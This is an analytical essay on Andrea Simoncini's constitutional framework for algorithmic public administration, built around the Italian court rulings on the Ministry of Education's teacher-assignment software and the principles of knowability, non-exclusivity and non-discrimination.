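# Andrea Simoncini on algorithmic public administration and Italian administrative case law

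## What Simoncini means by algorithmic administration

Andrea Simoncini, professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence, uses the term "algorithmic administration" for public administration in which software determines the content of decisions, rather than merely writing, storing or sending them. The best-known Italian example is the software that the Ministry of Education used, after a 2015 school reform, to assign teachers to posts and decide their transfer requests. Teachers and a teachers' union took the ministry to court. Simoncini has used the resulting judgments to work out what the Italian Constitution and European law require when a public body lets a machine determine the content of a decision.

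Simoncini came to the subject as a constitutional lawyer. According to his Università di Firenze staff page, *Ricevimento studenti e laureandi*, he was an assistant at the Italian Constitutional Court in 2002 and 2003, directed Florence's Department of Legal Sciences from 2019 to 2023, and leads a ministry-funded research project on safe AI for public administrations.

Simoncini developed the argument in three texts over about two years. In *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The unconstitutional algorithm"), published in the first 2019 issue of the *BioLaw Journal*, Simoncini (2019) drew three principles for automated decisions from European data-protection law: people can learn that such decisions exist and how they work, the decisions do not rest on the machine alone, and they do not discriminate. Later that year, in *Profili costituzionali della amministrazione algoritmica*, published in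 the *Rivista trimestrale di diritto pubblico*, Simoncini (2019) asked whether an "exclusively" algorithmic administration is conceivable, and answered that the Italian Constitution requires decisions to be voluntary, knowable and above all reasoned. The fullest statement of the argument is *Amministrazione digitale algoritmica. Il quadro costituzionale*, which appeared in a 2020 volume on digital public administration edited by Roberto Cavallo Perin and Diana-Urania Galetta. There Simoncini gave the principles a constitutional basis.

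### Technical power

Simoncini's framework rests on the thesis that constitutional law exists to limit power by legal means, that is, by limits a court can enforce. Constitutional law has therefore always had to adapt to the kind of sovereign it faced, and he divides its modern history accordingly. From the end of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, it had to contain the personal and military power of the monarch, and it did so through the general and abstract statutes of a parliament. The totalitarian regimes then showed that the state and its statutes could also be the danger. After the Second World War, states adopted "rigid" constitutions, which bind the legislature too, and international instruments for the protection of rights.

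In Simoncini's account, that second period ended with the twentieth century, and the power that now needs a limit is technical, whether private or public actors hold it. He describes this power with an old Latin formula for the sovereign, *superiorem non recognoscens* (one who recognises no superior). He mainly means information technology, because people use it to record and pass on their picture of the world. Earlier changes of this kind, such as writing and print, reshaped whole societies, and some of the skills they required became the content of rights. Learning to read and write, for example, is the minimum that the constitutional right to education guarantees. In the 2019 article, Simoncini defines the new power more concretely as the ownership and use of machines that compute faster than any human.

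The article also gives a legal reason for alarm. Lawyers, like moral philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, distinguish the agent who starts a course of action from the means the agent uses. A means helps to cause the result but has no discretion. Technology always counted as a means, and until a few years ago, Simoncini remarks, nobody would have thought of holding a car responsible for a death. Legal capacity, fault and administrative discretion all rest on this distinction, which becomes harder to maintain when people ask a machine to make a decision rather than carry out theirs. Simoncini also describes an indirect route, in which people still make the decision but base it on information supplied by technological platforms. He thinks the indirect route is more far-reaching, but his work on public administration concerns the direct one, in which the machine decides.

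This history is a sketch, and its last stage does not quite match the earlier ones, because monarchs and states hold power, while technology is a tool that someone owns or chooses to use. When an Italian ministry uses software to assign teachers, the ministry still holds the power over them, and the constitutional limits on the state already apply to it. The thesis does support the narrower claim that limits designed for human officials may not work as intended when software does the officials' work, and the rest of the framework needs only that claim.

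In 2025 Simoncini returned to sovereignty, power and liberty in *Sovranità, potere e libertà nell'era dell'AI*, the opening essay of a volume on artificial intelligence and parliaments. The focus has moved from ministries using ranking software to representative assemblies and generative AI. The volume still starts from the familiar premise that constitutional law exists to legitimate and limit power and to guarantee rights, and that AI affects both tasks.

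### Digital and algorithmic administration

Italy regulated digital administration fairly early. Legislative Decree 82 of 2005, the Code of Digital Administration, covers the use of computers to document, store and communicate administrative acts, and allows an electronic document to satisfy the requirement of written form. An official who considers an application, types a refusal in a word processor and sends it electronically is practising digital administration in this sense, but the official still makes the entire decision.

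The teachers' software, by contrast, took in the legal rules, the results of the recruitment competitions and the vacant posts, and produced the rankings that determined which teacher got which post. Simoncini treats algorithmic administration as a type of digital administration, and as the one that raises the harder constitutional problem.

In the mid-2000s, the lawyers C. Giurdanella and E. Guarnaccia had already drawn a similar distinction between administrative acts "in electronic form" and acts produced by "electronic processing". The regional administrative court in Rome used it in a 2017 case about the teachers' software. An act in electronic form is one that somebody has written on a computer. In electronic processing, the machine itself finds the relevant rules and data, connects them, and so determines what the act will say. The court added that the final document can then take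 any form the law allows, including paper. The medium therefore doesn't show whether an official or a machine determined the act's content.

Simoncini also lists foreign examples of administrative decisions based on algorithms. Australia's "Robodebt" system compared the incomes of people on social benefits across several data sources and automatically sent out repayment demands. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses predictive systems to select which chemicals to check. Only Robodebt plainly fits his own definition, because it determined what the state demanded of a person, while the agency's systems only guide inspections.

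Simoncini is also inconsistent about whether an algorithmic system has to learn. When he introduces such systems, he describes machine learning models, which learn from data and can therefore evaluate, predict and decide. By his own account, the software for the school competitions only performed extremely complex calculations, using rules that people had fixed beforehand. At one point he reads the judges' approval of automation in routine cases as a reference to digital administration in the strict sense, where technology only speeds up the completion of what human staff have already decided. By that standard, the leading Italian case would not be an example of algorithmic administration. When he turns to the constitutional principles, he includes every automated decision system, whether or not it learns, and only this wider scope fits all of his cases.

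### The law a reader needs

In Italy, people normally challenge a public authority's decision in an administrative court. Regional administrative courts hear cases first, and the one in Rome, the TAR Lazio, heard the teachers' cases. Appeals go to the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), the highest administrative court.

Much of the argument in those courts concerned the difference between bound and discretionary decisions. A decision is bound when the law regulates it so closely that the authority has no choice. If a statute grants an allowance to everyone over a certain age with an income below a certain figure, the office only has to check the age and the income. A decision is discretionary when the law sets the goal and leaves the authority to choose the means, which can include whether, when and how to act. The authority must then weigh public and private interests against each other,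 as when it chooses the route of a road. Simoncini takes these definitions from a textbook by the administrative lawyer Domenico Sorace.

The distinction matters for software because a conventional program deduces results from fixed rules, which suits bound decisions, whereas machine-learning systems make the kind of assessments that belong to discretion. Simoncini does not apply the distinction strictly, however. In the same article he writes that public decisions inevitably involve weighing, even when they are wholly bound, though on Sorace's definition such decisions should leave nothing to weigh. The remark makes better sense if he means that establishing the facts also takes judgment, for instance when an office has to decide whether a teacher's family situation meets the condition in the rules.

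Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general statute on administrative procedure, gives the people concerned a right to take part in the procedure and to see and copy the documents. The authority must state the reasons for its decision and put an official in charge of the procedure, with whom the citizen can deal in person. These requirements all presuppose someone in the office who can listen, answer and explain, so a fully automated procedure has difficulty meeting them.

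Three articles of the Constitution rank above the 1990 law. Article 97, which the law puts into practice, requires public administration to be impartial and to function well. Article 3 guarantees equality. Article 24 guarantees the right to bring a case and to defend oneself in court. The duty to give reasons directly supports these rights, because someone who does not know why an office refused a request can hardly contest the refusal, and a judge cannot retrace the reasoning. Parliament can change the 1990 law with an ordinary statute, but it cannot change the Constitution that way.

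Article 117 of the Constitution requires national and regional legislation to comply with European law. This includes the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data and limits decisions based solely on automated processing. Some article numbers appear in more than one of these texts. Article 3 of the 1990 law concerns reasons, while Article 3 of the Constitution concerns equality. Article 22 covers access to documents in the 1990 law and automated decisions in the GDPR.

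### Is a machine's decision a legal act?

The rules on participation, giving reasons and judicial review apply to administrative acts, so Simoncini first asks whether a decision made by a machine counts as an administrative act.

In both private and public law, Italian legal doctrine defines a legal fact as any event, natural or human, to which the law attaches a consequence. A death, for example, opens the succession to the dead person's property. Some legal facts consist of conscious and voluntary human behaviour, and these include legal acts, such as signing a contract or issuing a permit. The defining feature of an act is will. Costantino Mortati, a leading constitutional lawyer of the last century, defined acts in the proper sense as manifestations of a subject's will that the law treats as changing legal situations. The administrative lawyer Guido Zanobini used a broader definition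 that included declarations of knowledge, opinion or desire, but only because these too are voluntary expressions of a mind. Neither author argued that the mind had to be human, and Simoncini's impression on rereading them is that they took it for granted.

The law already recognises acts without a single human author. Companies and ministries perform them, and since 2001 Italian law has held organisations liable for crimes. Lawyers who interpret a statute seldom consider only what the legislators who voted for it intended. Simoncini holds that even these acts require a decision to pursue some end, and that they are defective if that decision is missing or badly formed. He therefore does not treat will as a convenient fiction that the law could extend to a computer.

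Machine decisions strain the scheme because they separate will from consciousness, which used to occur together. The philosopher of law Alessandro Levi wrote in 1950 that it would be superfluous to speak of "conscious" will, since an unconscious will would not be a will. Simoncini replies that present systems can choose and carry out behaviour suited to a goal while being wholly unconscious. He then adapts the criminal code's phrase about persons capable of understanding and of willing, and calls these machines capable of understanding but not of willing. The two statements are hard to reconcile. In the first he credits machines with a will, meaning the selection of means to an end, and in the second he denies them one, meaning the freedom to obey a rule or break it. His argument needs the second sense because he ties will to human liberty, which machines lack.

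In the teachers' cases, the TAR Lazio came close in 2018 to denying that impersonal computation is administrative activity at all, whereas the Council of State found the necessary will in the general rule that people had written into the software. Simoncini understands the first court's unease, but thinks an absolute ban on algorithmic decisions risks being anachronistic and probably unworkable. The spread of these tools is hard to stop, and European law contains no absolute ban, even for decisions that affect fundamental freedoms. He finds it more realistic to give these "acts without will" their own legal regime, so that people can check them, test them against the law and challenge them in court. He calls this regime the constitutional rule of technology, on the model of the rule of law.

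These reasons are practical and do not settle the conceptual question, since a practice can be widespread without its products being acts. The new regime is also hard to reconcile with his position a year earlier, that voluntariness is one of the Constitution's requirements for a public decision. The difficulty partly eases because he is rejecting a ban on algorithmic decisions as such. He still holds that when a decision affects a person's rights, the procedure must allow a human being to intervene.

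He also offers a fallback argument. Even if a purely algorithmic decision is not an act, because it expresses no will, it is still a fact with legal consequences. An administration whose software injured somebody's rights would therefore face ordinary civil, criminal and administrative liability, as any private party would. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament expressed concern that traditional rules would not identify who must pay for damage caused by an autonomous robot. That concern has less force when a public body uses the software. In disputes over online application systems that broke down, Italian courts have treated the software as part of the administration's own organisation and held the administration responsible for its faults.

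Simoncini acknowledges that the fallback has a drawback, because the legal regime of acts does not extend to facts. He would therefore like legislation to create a special category for "robotic decisions", with stronger protection for the people concerned. Without that legislation, a teacher whom the software had sent to the far end of the country could perhaps obtain damages, but a court would have no act to annul, and the administration would have no duty under the 1990 law to explain the posting.

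## The teacher-assignment rulings and how Simoncini reads them

### The school reform and its software

Law 107 of 2015, which Italians call *la buona scuola* ("the good school"), authorised the Ministry of Education to hire teachers permanently under an extraordinary national plan. In phase B, the ministry filled posts still vacant after an ordinary recruitment round. In phase C, it filled additional posts meant for extending the curriculum and covering short absences. Teachers made one application for both phases, in which they ranked all the provinces of Italy. Those qualified for learning-support posts also said whether they preferred these or ordinary posts. The law required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in the order ranked and, within each province, to consider the types of post in the teacher's order of preference.

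In 2016 the ministry held a separate, extraordinary round of transfers ("mobility") for the coming school year. It used software for both recruitment and transfers, so some of the rulings concern one and some the other. A private company, HPE Services, wrote the transfer program under a contract for the ministry's information systems.

The teachers in the Council of State's judgment no. 2270 of 8 April 2019 were on the Bari ranking lists and had asked for upper secondary schools. In phase B they received lower secondary posts, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in phase C, teachers ranked below them got permanent posts in their chosen subject and home province. The judges did not establish the cause. The order of the phases may explain part of it, since the higher-ranked teachers were given posts vacant in phase B, before the additional posts became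 available. If so, the fault was in the plan rather than in the code, but the teachers could not tell without access to the program.

In the transfer cases, teachers hired in phase C complained that the software had moved them to provinces farther from home, although the provinces they had ranked first had free posts.

### Access to the source code

The earliest of these rulings concerned only the right to see the program. The teachers' union Gilda-Unams and its national coordinator asked the ministry to disclose the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. The ministry gave them a memorandum that summarised the transfer rules and described, in Italian, how the software prepared the data, assigned areas and schools, and released the results. The union's lawyer objected that the memorandum was not the source code and omitted some of the variables in the rules. The ministry replied that source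 code was not an "administrative document" under the 1990 law on procedure and was protected as intellectual property.

TAR Lazio ruled for the union in judgment no. 3769 of 2017. The court reasoned that the software carried out the whole procedure, from collecting the data to choosing each teacher's post. For the purposes of access, it therefore counted as an administrative act in computerised form, even though a private company had written it. Although most citizens cannot read code, they can hire a programmer to do so. The memorandum could not replace the code, because it came from one side of the dispute and only the code could reveal a programming error. Copyright protects the commercial exploitation of a work, so it did not prevent the union from reading and copying the code to defend its members.

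The court also considered whether software may make discretionary decisions. It accepted automation for bound decisions and noted that most scholars considered discretion largely incompatible with automation. It then suggested that the test might be whether someone can reconstruct the reasoning behind the act, whatever the type of decision. It did not settle the question, because it considered the transfers bound. In its view, the data were numerous but objective, and the ministry only had to combine them correctly.

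In his 2020 chapter, Simoncini reads this passage in two incompatible ways, each time attributing to the court a view it had not adopted. When he summarises the case, he writes that the court allowed the algorithm only because the power was bound. Later, when discussing the duty to give reasons, he quotes the suggestion about reconstructing the reasoning as if it were the court's position, omitting the introductory words "one might hold that".

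### Software in the service of the official

On 10 September 2018 the same section of the TAR Lazio decided a group of cases, nos 9224 to 9230, about the assignments themselves. Simoncini describes them as disputes over posts for the winners of a recruitment competition, but the later appeal shows that at least no. 9230 concerned the 2016 transfers.

The court held that there had been no real administrative activity, because the ministry had handed the entire procedure to an impersonal algorithm. No number of applicants or degree of complexity could justify that. It reasoned that a program could not assess the particulars of a case, hear the people concerned or give them reasons. The official therefore had to remain the *dominus*, or master, of the procedure, and software could only have a "serving" role, even if it worked perfectly. The court relied on the 1990 law and directly on Articles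 3, 24 and 97 of the Constitution and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial.

In *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, Simoncini calls this ruling an almost total rejection of algorithms in administrative decisions, in which the difference between bound and discretionary decisions seems to disappear. On a closer reading, though, he thinks the court based its decision on the serving role of algorithms, so officials can still use artificial intelligence as support. This is a fair reading of the court's words, but it makes little difference to the ministry, whose software was meant to produce the assignments without an official working through each one.

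### The algorithmic rule

The Bari teachers had lost at first instance in 2016. While their appeal was pending, the Council of State ordered the ministry to re-examine their cases "beyond computer automatisms" and to offer them suitable local posts. The ministry did so, and by the 2018/19 school year the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. In April 2019 the Council upheld their appeal and confirmed those posts in ruling no. 2270 (misprinted as 2770 in the 2020 chapter).

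The judges viewed automation much more favorably than the TAR had. They thought the law should encourage a procedure leading straight to the final decision for large numbers of standard applications with verifiable data and no discretionary assessment, because it saves time and rules out negligence or bad faith by the official. They even presented the absence of human intervention in such sorting as a proper application of Article 97 of the Constitution, which the TAR had used against automation.

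They could say this because of how they understood the program. The technical rule that governs an algorithm, the Council of State held, is a general administrative rule. People make it and the machine only applies it, even if the machine does so entirely on its own. Several consequences follow from this idea of an "algorithmic rule":

- The rule has full legal force despite its mathematical form, so it must meet the usual standards of publicity, transparency, reasonableness and proportionality.
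- It cannot leave any discretion to the computer. It must provide a definite solution for every possible case, however improbable, and the authority exercises its discretion when it designs the tool.
- The authority must balance the interests involved beforehand and keep testing and updating the program, especially if the program learns.
- A court must be able to review the whole process, including how the program was built, what data went into it and whether the rule itself is reasonable.

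The ministry failed this review because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the available posts. The judges treated this defect as sufficient on its own, but added that the results appeared illogical and seemed to conflict with the legal requirement to follow the teachers' preferences.

Simoncini admires the construction as truly creative. As far as he knows, no court had used the notion of an algorithmic rule before. He divides the doctrine into "algorithmic legality", under which each automated decision must conform to the rule in the program, and "algorithmic transparency", under which people must be able to know and understand that rule. He also sees a difficulty in treating code as a legal rule, because judges will need experts to tell them what the rule is. Courts regularly appoint experts to help them with facts, but under the maxim *iura novit curia* they are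 supposed to know the law themselves.

The TAR Lazio did not immediately follow the Council. Seven weeks later, in judgment no. 6606 of 27 May 2019, it annulled transfers to areas that the teachers had not requested or had listed only as a last resort. It adopted the reasoning of no. 9224 in full, repeating that an algorithm can never secure the procedural guarantees of the 1990 law, even if its makers have programmed it to consider personal circumstances, qualifications and scores. A law journal printed the judgment under the heading "No to the use of algorithms in administrative proceedings", with a note that the Council's April ruling seemed partly to conflict with it.

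Simoncini's chapter does not discuss no. 6606. It covers TAR rulings on teachers only from 2017 and 2018, which the Council of State then appears to correct. The actual development was less orderly. The chapter includes another sign of this from a different kind of dispute, over an online application system. In that case, in May 2020, the Council too wrote that computer procedures must keep a "serving" position.

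### What judgment 8472 decided

The ministry appealed against judgment no. 9230 of 2018. The Council of State dismissed the appeal in judgment no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, upholding the teachers' victory but for different reasons.

The ministry had argued that its algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own directives. The judges answered that the ministry had assumed the program operated lawfully, when it had to prove this and explain it in technical terms, at least by setting out the instructions given and how the program worked. The ministry had not done so, and the fact that no one could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was again enough to invalidate the procedure. This went further than the April ruling because the defect lay in the opacity of the method itself. In the April case, as the judges pointed out, the claimants had also proved specific breaches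 of the law.

The judges disagreed with the TAR that the whole 1990 law applies indiscriminately to algorithmic administration. Parliament wrote that law before the technological revolution reached public offices, and the judges did not think that mechanically complying with every detail would remove the dangers. As examples of these details, they gave the formal notice that a procedure has begun and the official in charge, who obviously cannot be a machine unless the law expressly allows it. They thought people mainly need transparency, which they connected with the duty to give reasons. They also distanced themselves from the TAR's references to Orwell and asked for an unemotional approach.

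Part of the appeal, unrelated to the software, concerned a rule that kept learning-support teachers in that type of post for five years. The ministry had made no exception to let them take part in the transfers to ordinary posts. The TAR had found this unequal, and the Council agreed.

The judgment is best known for three principles that the judges drew from European law: knowability, non-exclusivity and algorithmic non-discrimination. They concluded that the ministry had not followed these principles in using its algorithm, but the only failing they described was that nobody could understand the assignments. They did not identify a point at which an official should have stepped in, or a group against which the program had discriminated. The case therefore shows much more about how the Council applies knowability than about how it applies the other two principles. According to Simoncini,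 the same section took the same approach in nos 8473 and 8474, issued on the same day, and in no. 881 of 4 February 2020.

Simoncini writes that the Council adopted many of the TAR's considerations, with minor refinements. This understates the change in no. 8472, where the judges kept the result but replaced the main argument about software. The difference affects his framework because he later takes its constitutional basis largely from the 2018 rulings.

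### Wording shared with Simoncini's article

Several passages of no. 8472 match *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* almost word for word. Simoncini last checked the article's web references on 4 February 2019, ten months before the judgment.

Paragraph 14.3 quotes the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics with the same two omissions as section 3 of the article, and introduces it with nearly the same remark about how effectively it makes the point. Paragraph 15.1 defines knowability exactly as the article does. In paragraph 15.2, on non-exclusivity, the judges cite the same American case, *Loomis*, and use the article's phrase in requiring a human contribution able to "control, validate or refute" the automatic decision. Paragraph 15.3 reproduces most of the article's long extract from the GDPR's preamble and ends with the same observation, that correcting biased input data requires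 the cooperation of the people who train the machines.

The most telling match is that both texts wrongly cite Article 42 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for the right to good administration, including the duty to give reasons. That right is in Article 41, while Article 42 concerns access to documents. Two writers working independently are unlikely to cut the same quotation in the same places and also get the same article number wrong, so the judges probably worked from Simoncini's article or from a text that had copied it.

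The passages do not name Simoncini, but neither this judgment nor no. 2270 names any legal scholar, although both refer to scholarship in general terms. In *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, the administrative lawyer Enrico Carloni (2020) describes the wider pattern, without referring to these passages: neither the Code of Digital Administration nor the 1990 law settles when an authority may let an algorithm decide, so the administrative courts have largely had to work out solutions themselves, in "a rich dialogue" with scholars.

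The judges adopted the principles in Simoncini's article without his reservations about them. He had called non-discrimination the "missing principle" because it appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in its binding articles, and he had criticised non-exclusivity as inherently weak.

The overlap also affects how much support the case law gives him. In the 2020 chapter, Simoncini writes that non-discrimination already exists in Italian case law and that scholarship had in some way called for it, citing his own article. If the court took the argument from that article, its endorsement gives the principle legal weight but does not independently confirm that the principle follows from European law. He also wrongly lists no. 2270 among the rulings that contain the principle. That judgment does not mention the GDPR, and the three principles first appear together in no. 8472, after he had published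 them.

### Bound and discretionary decisions

Simoncini shares the Council's aims but considers its principles "extremely limited" in scope. He concludes that the principles cover only bound decisions, because the algorithmic rule leaves no discretion in its application. He treats the evaluations of systems that learn from data as discretionary, and argues that the Constitution requires new principles for these systems.

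The text of no. 8472 contradicts Simoncini's conclusion about scope. In paragraph 11, the Council of State found no reason, in principle or in practice, to confine algorithms to bound decisions. It even questioned whether the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions is still tenable, since every exercise of public authority involves at least checking that the choice serves the purposes set by law. It accepted that software may be easier to use for bound decisions, but said discretionary ones can also benefit, especially those that depend on technical expertise. The judges also described the algorithm as an organisational module and a tool for conducting the procedure, which differs from their colleagues' description in April. They did not repeat the requirement that it leave no room for discretion, which is the premise of Simoncini's argument.

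Even the April ruling, no. 2270, allows discretion in automated procedures, but moves it to the design stage. Suppose a ministry has to decide how many points a teacher should get for years of service and how many for caring for a disabled relative. If the law leaves the weighting open, the ministry may use its discretion to set the weights and write them into the program, which then applies them to thousands of teachers without any discretion. The ministry may not leave that choice to the program.

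Simoncini knows that the later rulings go further. Two pages before he limits the principles to bound decisions, he quotes the Council's statement, repeated in no. 881, that nothing prevents the use of algorithms for discretionary decisions. Shortly after setting the limit, he complains that the Council extended principles suited to bound decisions to learning systems, which work quite differently. This complaint makes sense only if the principles apply beyond bound decisions. It is also the stronger version of his argument, because it concerns whether the principles work outside bound decisions rather than whether the Council meant them to.

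On that question he has a good case. The judges in no. 8472 described the transfers as free of any discretionary assessment, so they were not reviewing a discretionary algorithm, and their remarks in paragraph 11 were not necessary to the decision. They also required the ministry to explain its instructions and the program's operations only so far as these can be reconstructed. For a conventional program, that mostly means disclosing and translating the code. A system that derives its criteria from data may have no comparable instructions to disclose.

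Carloni similarly distinguishes algorithms that carry out instructions people can know and repeat from those that learn for themselves and are not fully predictable. He writes that algorithms that predict instead of deducing raise in new terms the question of compatibility with the traditional principles of administrative law. This distinction is separate from the one between bound and discretionary decisions. An authority could use a learning system to check a fact in a bound procedure, such as whether a document is genuine, or a simple points formula to carry out a discretionary policy. Simoncini's objection applies most strongly to the learning system, even though the decision in that case is bound.

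## Non-exclusivity: why a human must take part in the decision

Under the principle of non-exclusivity, a decision that significantly affects a person must not rest on an automated process alone. In 2019 Simoncini defined the principle as requiring that someone in the decision process be able to check the machine's output and confirm or overturn it. Programmers call this design "human in the loop", because the machine needs a person's input to produce its result.

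Simoncini's 2020 version is looser in one respect. He writes that technology may support an official but never replace the whole procedure or whole stages of it, and that the authority must always provide for the *possibility* of human intervention. In a national round of teacher transfers, the 2019 wording suggests that an official looks at each transfer before it takes effect, while under the 2020 wording it might be enough for an official to correct a transfer after a teacher complains.

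Judgment no. 8472 leaves the matter open. The Council of State required a human contribution to the decision. Yet it also encouraged procedures in which the computer leads directly to the final decision, and it accepted that people may set up or control the program before, during or after it runs.

### When the portal fails

Online applications are the simplest example. Public bodies often accept applications for competitions, tenders and benefits only through a portal. If the portal goes down just before the deadline, or deletes an application, the applicant is excluded from the procedure even though no official has decided anything. In June 2020 the TAR Lazio called such systems manifestly unreasonable because a technical fault took the place of an administrative decision.

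The courts also treat online deadlines differently from paper ones. Someone who sends a paper application bears the risk of a strike or an accident on the way. But even a careful applicant cannot predict how long an upload will take, which depends on how the administration has configured its system.

In judgment no. 3148 of 18 May 2020, the Council of State called for parallel, traditional procedures that an office could open in an emergency when its portal failed, even if the portal's work was purely mechanical. Simoncini links the idea to an office's duty to help applicants correct defects in their applications, known as *soccorso procedimentale* (procedural assistance). A rigid program cannot give that help. He is less clear about the parallel procedure's status, presenting it first as something the judges require and later as their wish for future law.

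The portal cases show only that an official must be able to step in when software malfunctions. Simoncini wants the non-exclusivity principle to apply equally when the software works as intended, so he needs another legal basis for it.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR is a possible legal basis for requiring a human to take part in the decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It binds both public bodies and private companies, but allows a wholly automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, authorised by European or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

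Simoncini finds these exceptions so wide that he wonders when the rule would ever apply. He considers consent a fiction when refusing it means giving up the services of a large technology company. By 2020 he had added the example of the pandemic, when people needed videoconferencing platforms for work and school. Public bodies also ask for consent on their portals, and he thinks this is enough to make any automated decision lawful.

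The statutory exception worries Simoncini most, because people often have no choice about taking part in an administrative procedure. When a decision rests on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. He argues that these guarantees do not apply when a statute authorises the decision. Even where they do apply, human intervention comes only after the automated decision.

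The regulation is stricter than this account suggests. A statute can authorise automated decisions only if it also lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that these measures must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The guarantees therefore still apply, but they must come from the statute rather than the regulation.

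The consent exception is also narrower for public bodies than Simoncini suggests. According to the GDPR's preamble, organisations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when one of them is a public authority. Ticking a box about data processing is also not explicit consent to an automated decision.

It is unclear whether Italian law generally authorises fully automated decisions. Since 2020, Article 3-bis of the 1990 law on procedure has required administrations to act through computerised tools. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, argue that this covers automation within a procedure, such as collecting documents or processing data, but not the final decision. On their reading, a ministry that wants software to decide alone needs a more specific legal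 basis. Simoncini's complaint about the exceptions applies better to the large platforms than to Italian ministries.

### Does the Italian Constitution protect more?

Simoncini argues that Italian law is stricter than the GDPR on this point. In his account, the administrative courts derive non-exclusivity directly from the Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, so a wholly automated public decision affecting someone's rights is unconstitutional. Neither consent nor a contract can cure the defect, and he believes a special statute cannot either. He attributes the difference to the values each system puts first, with European law leaning towards the free circulation of data, an economic resource, and Italian law towards the freedom of the person.

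The case law supports this claim less than Simoncini suggests. The constitutional language comes from the TAR's 2018 rulings, and the Council of State replaced that reasoning on appeal. When the Council of State adopted non-exclusivity in no. 8472, it relied on Article 22, which he considers too weak.

The judgment contains one argument from Italian law that Simoncini could have used. The decision must be attributable to the body to which the law gives the power, and that body must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. The judges based this requirement on the principle of legality, and a citizen could hardly waive it by consenting. But while it requires a responsible office, it does not obviously require a person to take part in every decision, and Parliament could presumably regulate the matter differently.

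The part about a special statute is a prediction, because none of the teachers' cases involved a law that expressly authorised wholly automated decisions, and only the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute. The best evidence of what that court might do is Simoncini's survey, in the 2019 article, of its rulings on rigid legal rules that leave a judge no room to consider the individual. The court has struck down such rules in areas including repeat offending, compulsory pre-trial custody and immigration policing. But in 1972 it accepted a conclusive presumption, later abolished by Parliament, that certain offenders who lacked mental capacity were dangerous, and in 2014 it tolerated fixed criteria for compensating some personal injuries.

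These rulings mostly concern judges and punishment, so they apply only partly to administration. A statute that let software alone decide whether a family is fit to foster a child would be at serious risk of being struck down. The constitutional argument for requiring an official to confirm each payment of an allowance that depends only on age and income is much weaker. France's Constitutional Council reached a different result in 2018, when it accepted wholly algorithmic administrative decisions, subject to conditions.

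A stricter Italian rule would also conflict with European law less than Simoncini expects. Article 22 of the GDPR permits member states to authorise automated decisions but does not oblige them to. If the Italian Constitution prevented Parliament from authorising such decisions, it would not conflict with the GDPR.

### Later legislation

Since Simoncini wrote, Parliament has enacted much of the protection he looked for in the Constitution. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code encourages contracting authorities to automate their work, including with artificial intelligence, but sets conditions, including the "non-exclusivity of the algorithmic decision". The code defines this condition in almost the same words as Simoncini's 2019 article, which probably reached it through judgment no. 8472 or its successors. The code makes no exception for consent or contract. It also protects companies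 that bid for public contracts, whereas the GDPR protects only natural persons.

Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, allows all public authorities to use AI only as a tool to support their decisions. A person remains solely responsible for any measure or procedure that involves it. This is close to the "serving role" that the TAR insisted on in 2018.

However, the law probably does not cover the software in the teachers' cases. It takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR and the case law would therefore probably still govern a conventional program that ranks teachers by fixed criteria.

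Simoncini said that Italian law protects people more strongly than Article 22, and in these areas it now does. But the protection comes from ordinary statutes, which Parliament can amend or repeal. His constitutional claim would matter most if it did, and no court has yet had to test that claim.

Article 22 may also change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). It wanted to recast Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are permitted, and to allow them for contracts even if a human could have taken the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban.

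The member states also seemed reluctant. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that their first compromise draft no longer contained the change. They settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but still had to negotiate with the Parliament. At that point the original Article 22 remained in force.

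### How advice captures the decision

Simoncini doubts that a law requiring a human in every decision would achieve much, and his example is the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. In 2013 police arrested Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He received six years in prison and five under supervision. In explaining the sentence, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial program for estimating the risk of reoffending, had rated him a high risk. The defence could not examine how the program weighed its factors, because the company treated this as a trade secret.

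The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that the score had not been decisive, since the judge had independent grounds, and that courts remained free to disregard the program. Simoncini sees this as an application of non-exclusivity that also shows how easily a decision-maker can satisfy the principle. An official who adopts the machine's answer can always say that he considered it and happened to agree. The person affected would have to prove that the official relied on nothing else, which Simoncini calls a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is practically impossible to give.

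Simoncini's summary of the case omits that the prosecution had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and that the judge took this into account when sentencing him. The sentence therefore looks less dependent on the score than it does in the summary.

Simoncini also makes a broader argument that does not depend on *Loomis*. He writes that once an automated system enters a human decision process, it tends over time to "capture" the decision, because it is convenient rather than because it is accurate. Accepting the output spares the official the work of examining the case and finding reasons, and makes the decision look scientific and neutral. Departing from it takes effort and carries a risk, like that of a doctor who overrules a diagnostic machine and turns out to be wrong. Simoncini compares the output to a default option, which people are free to change but usually leave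 in place.

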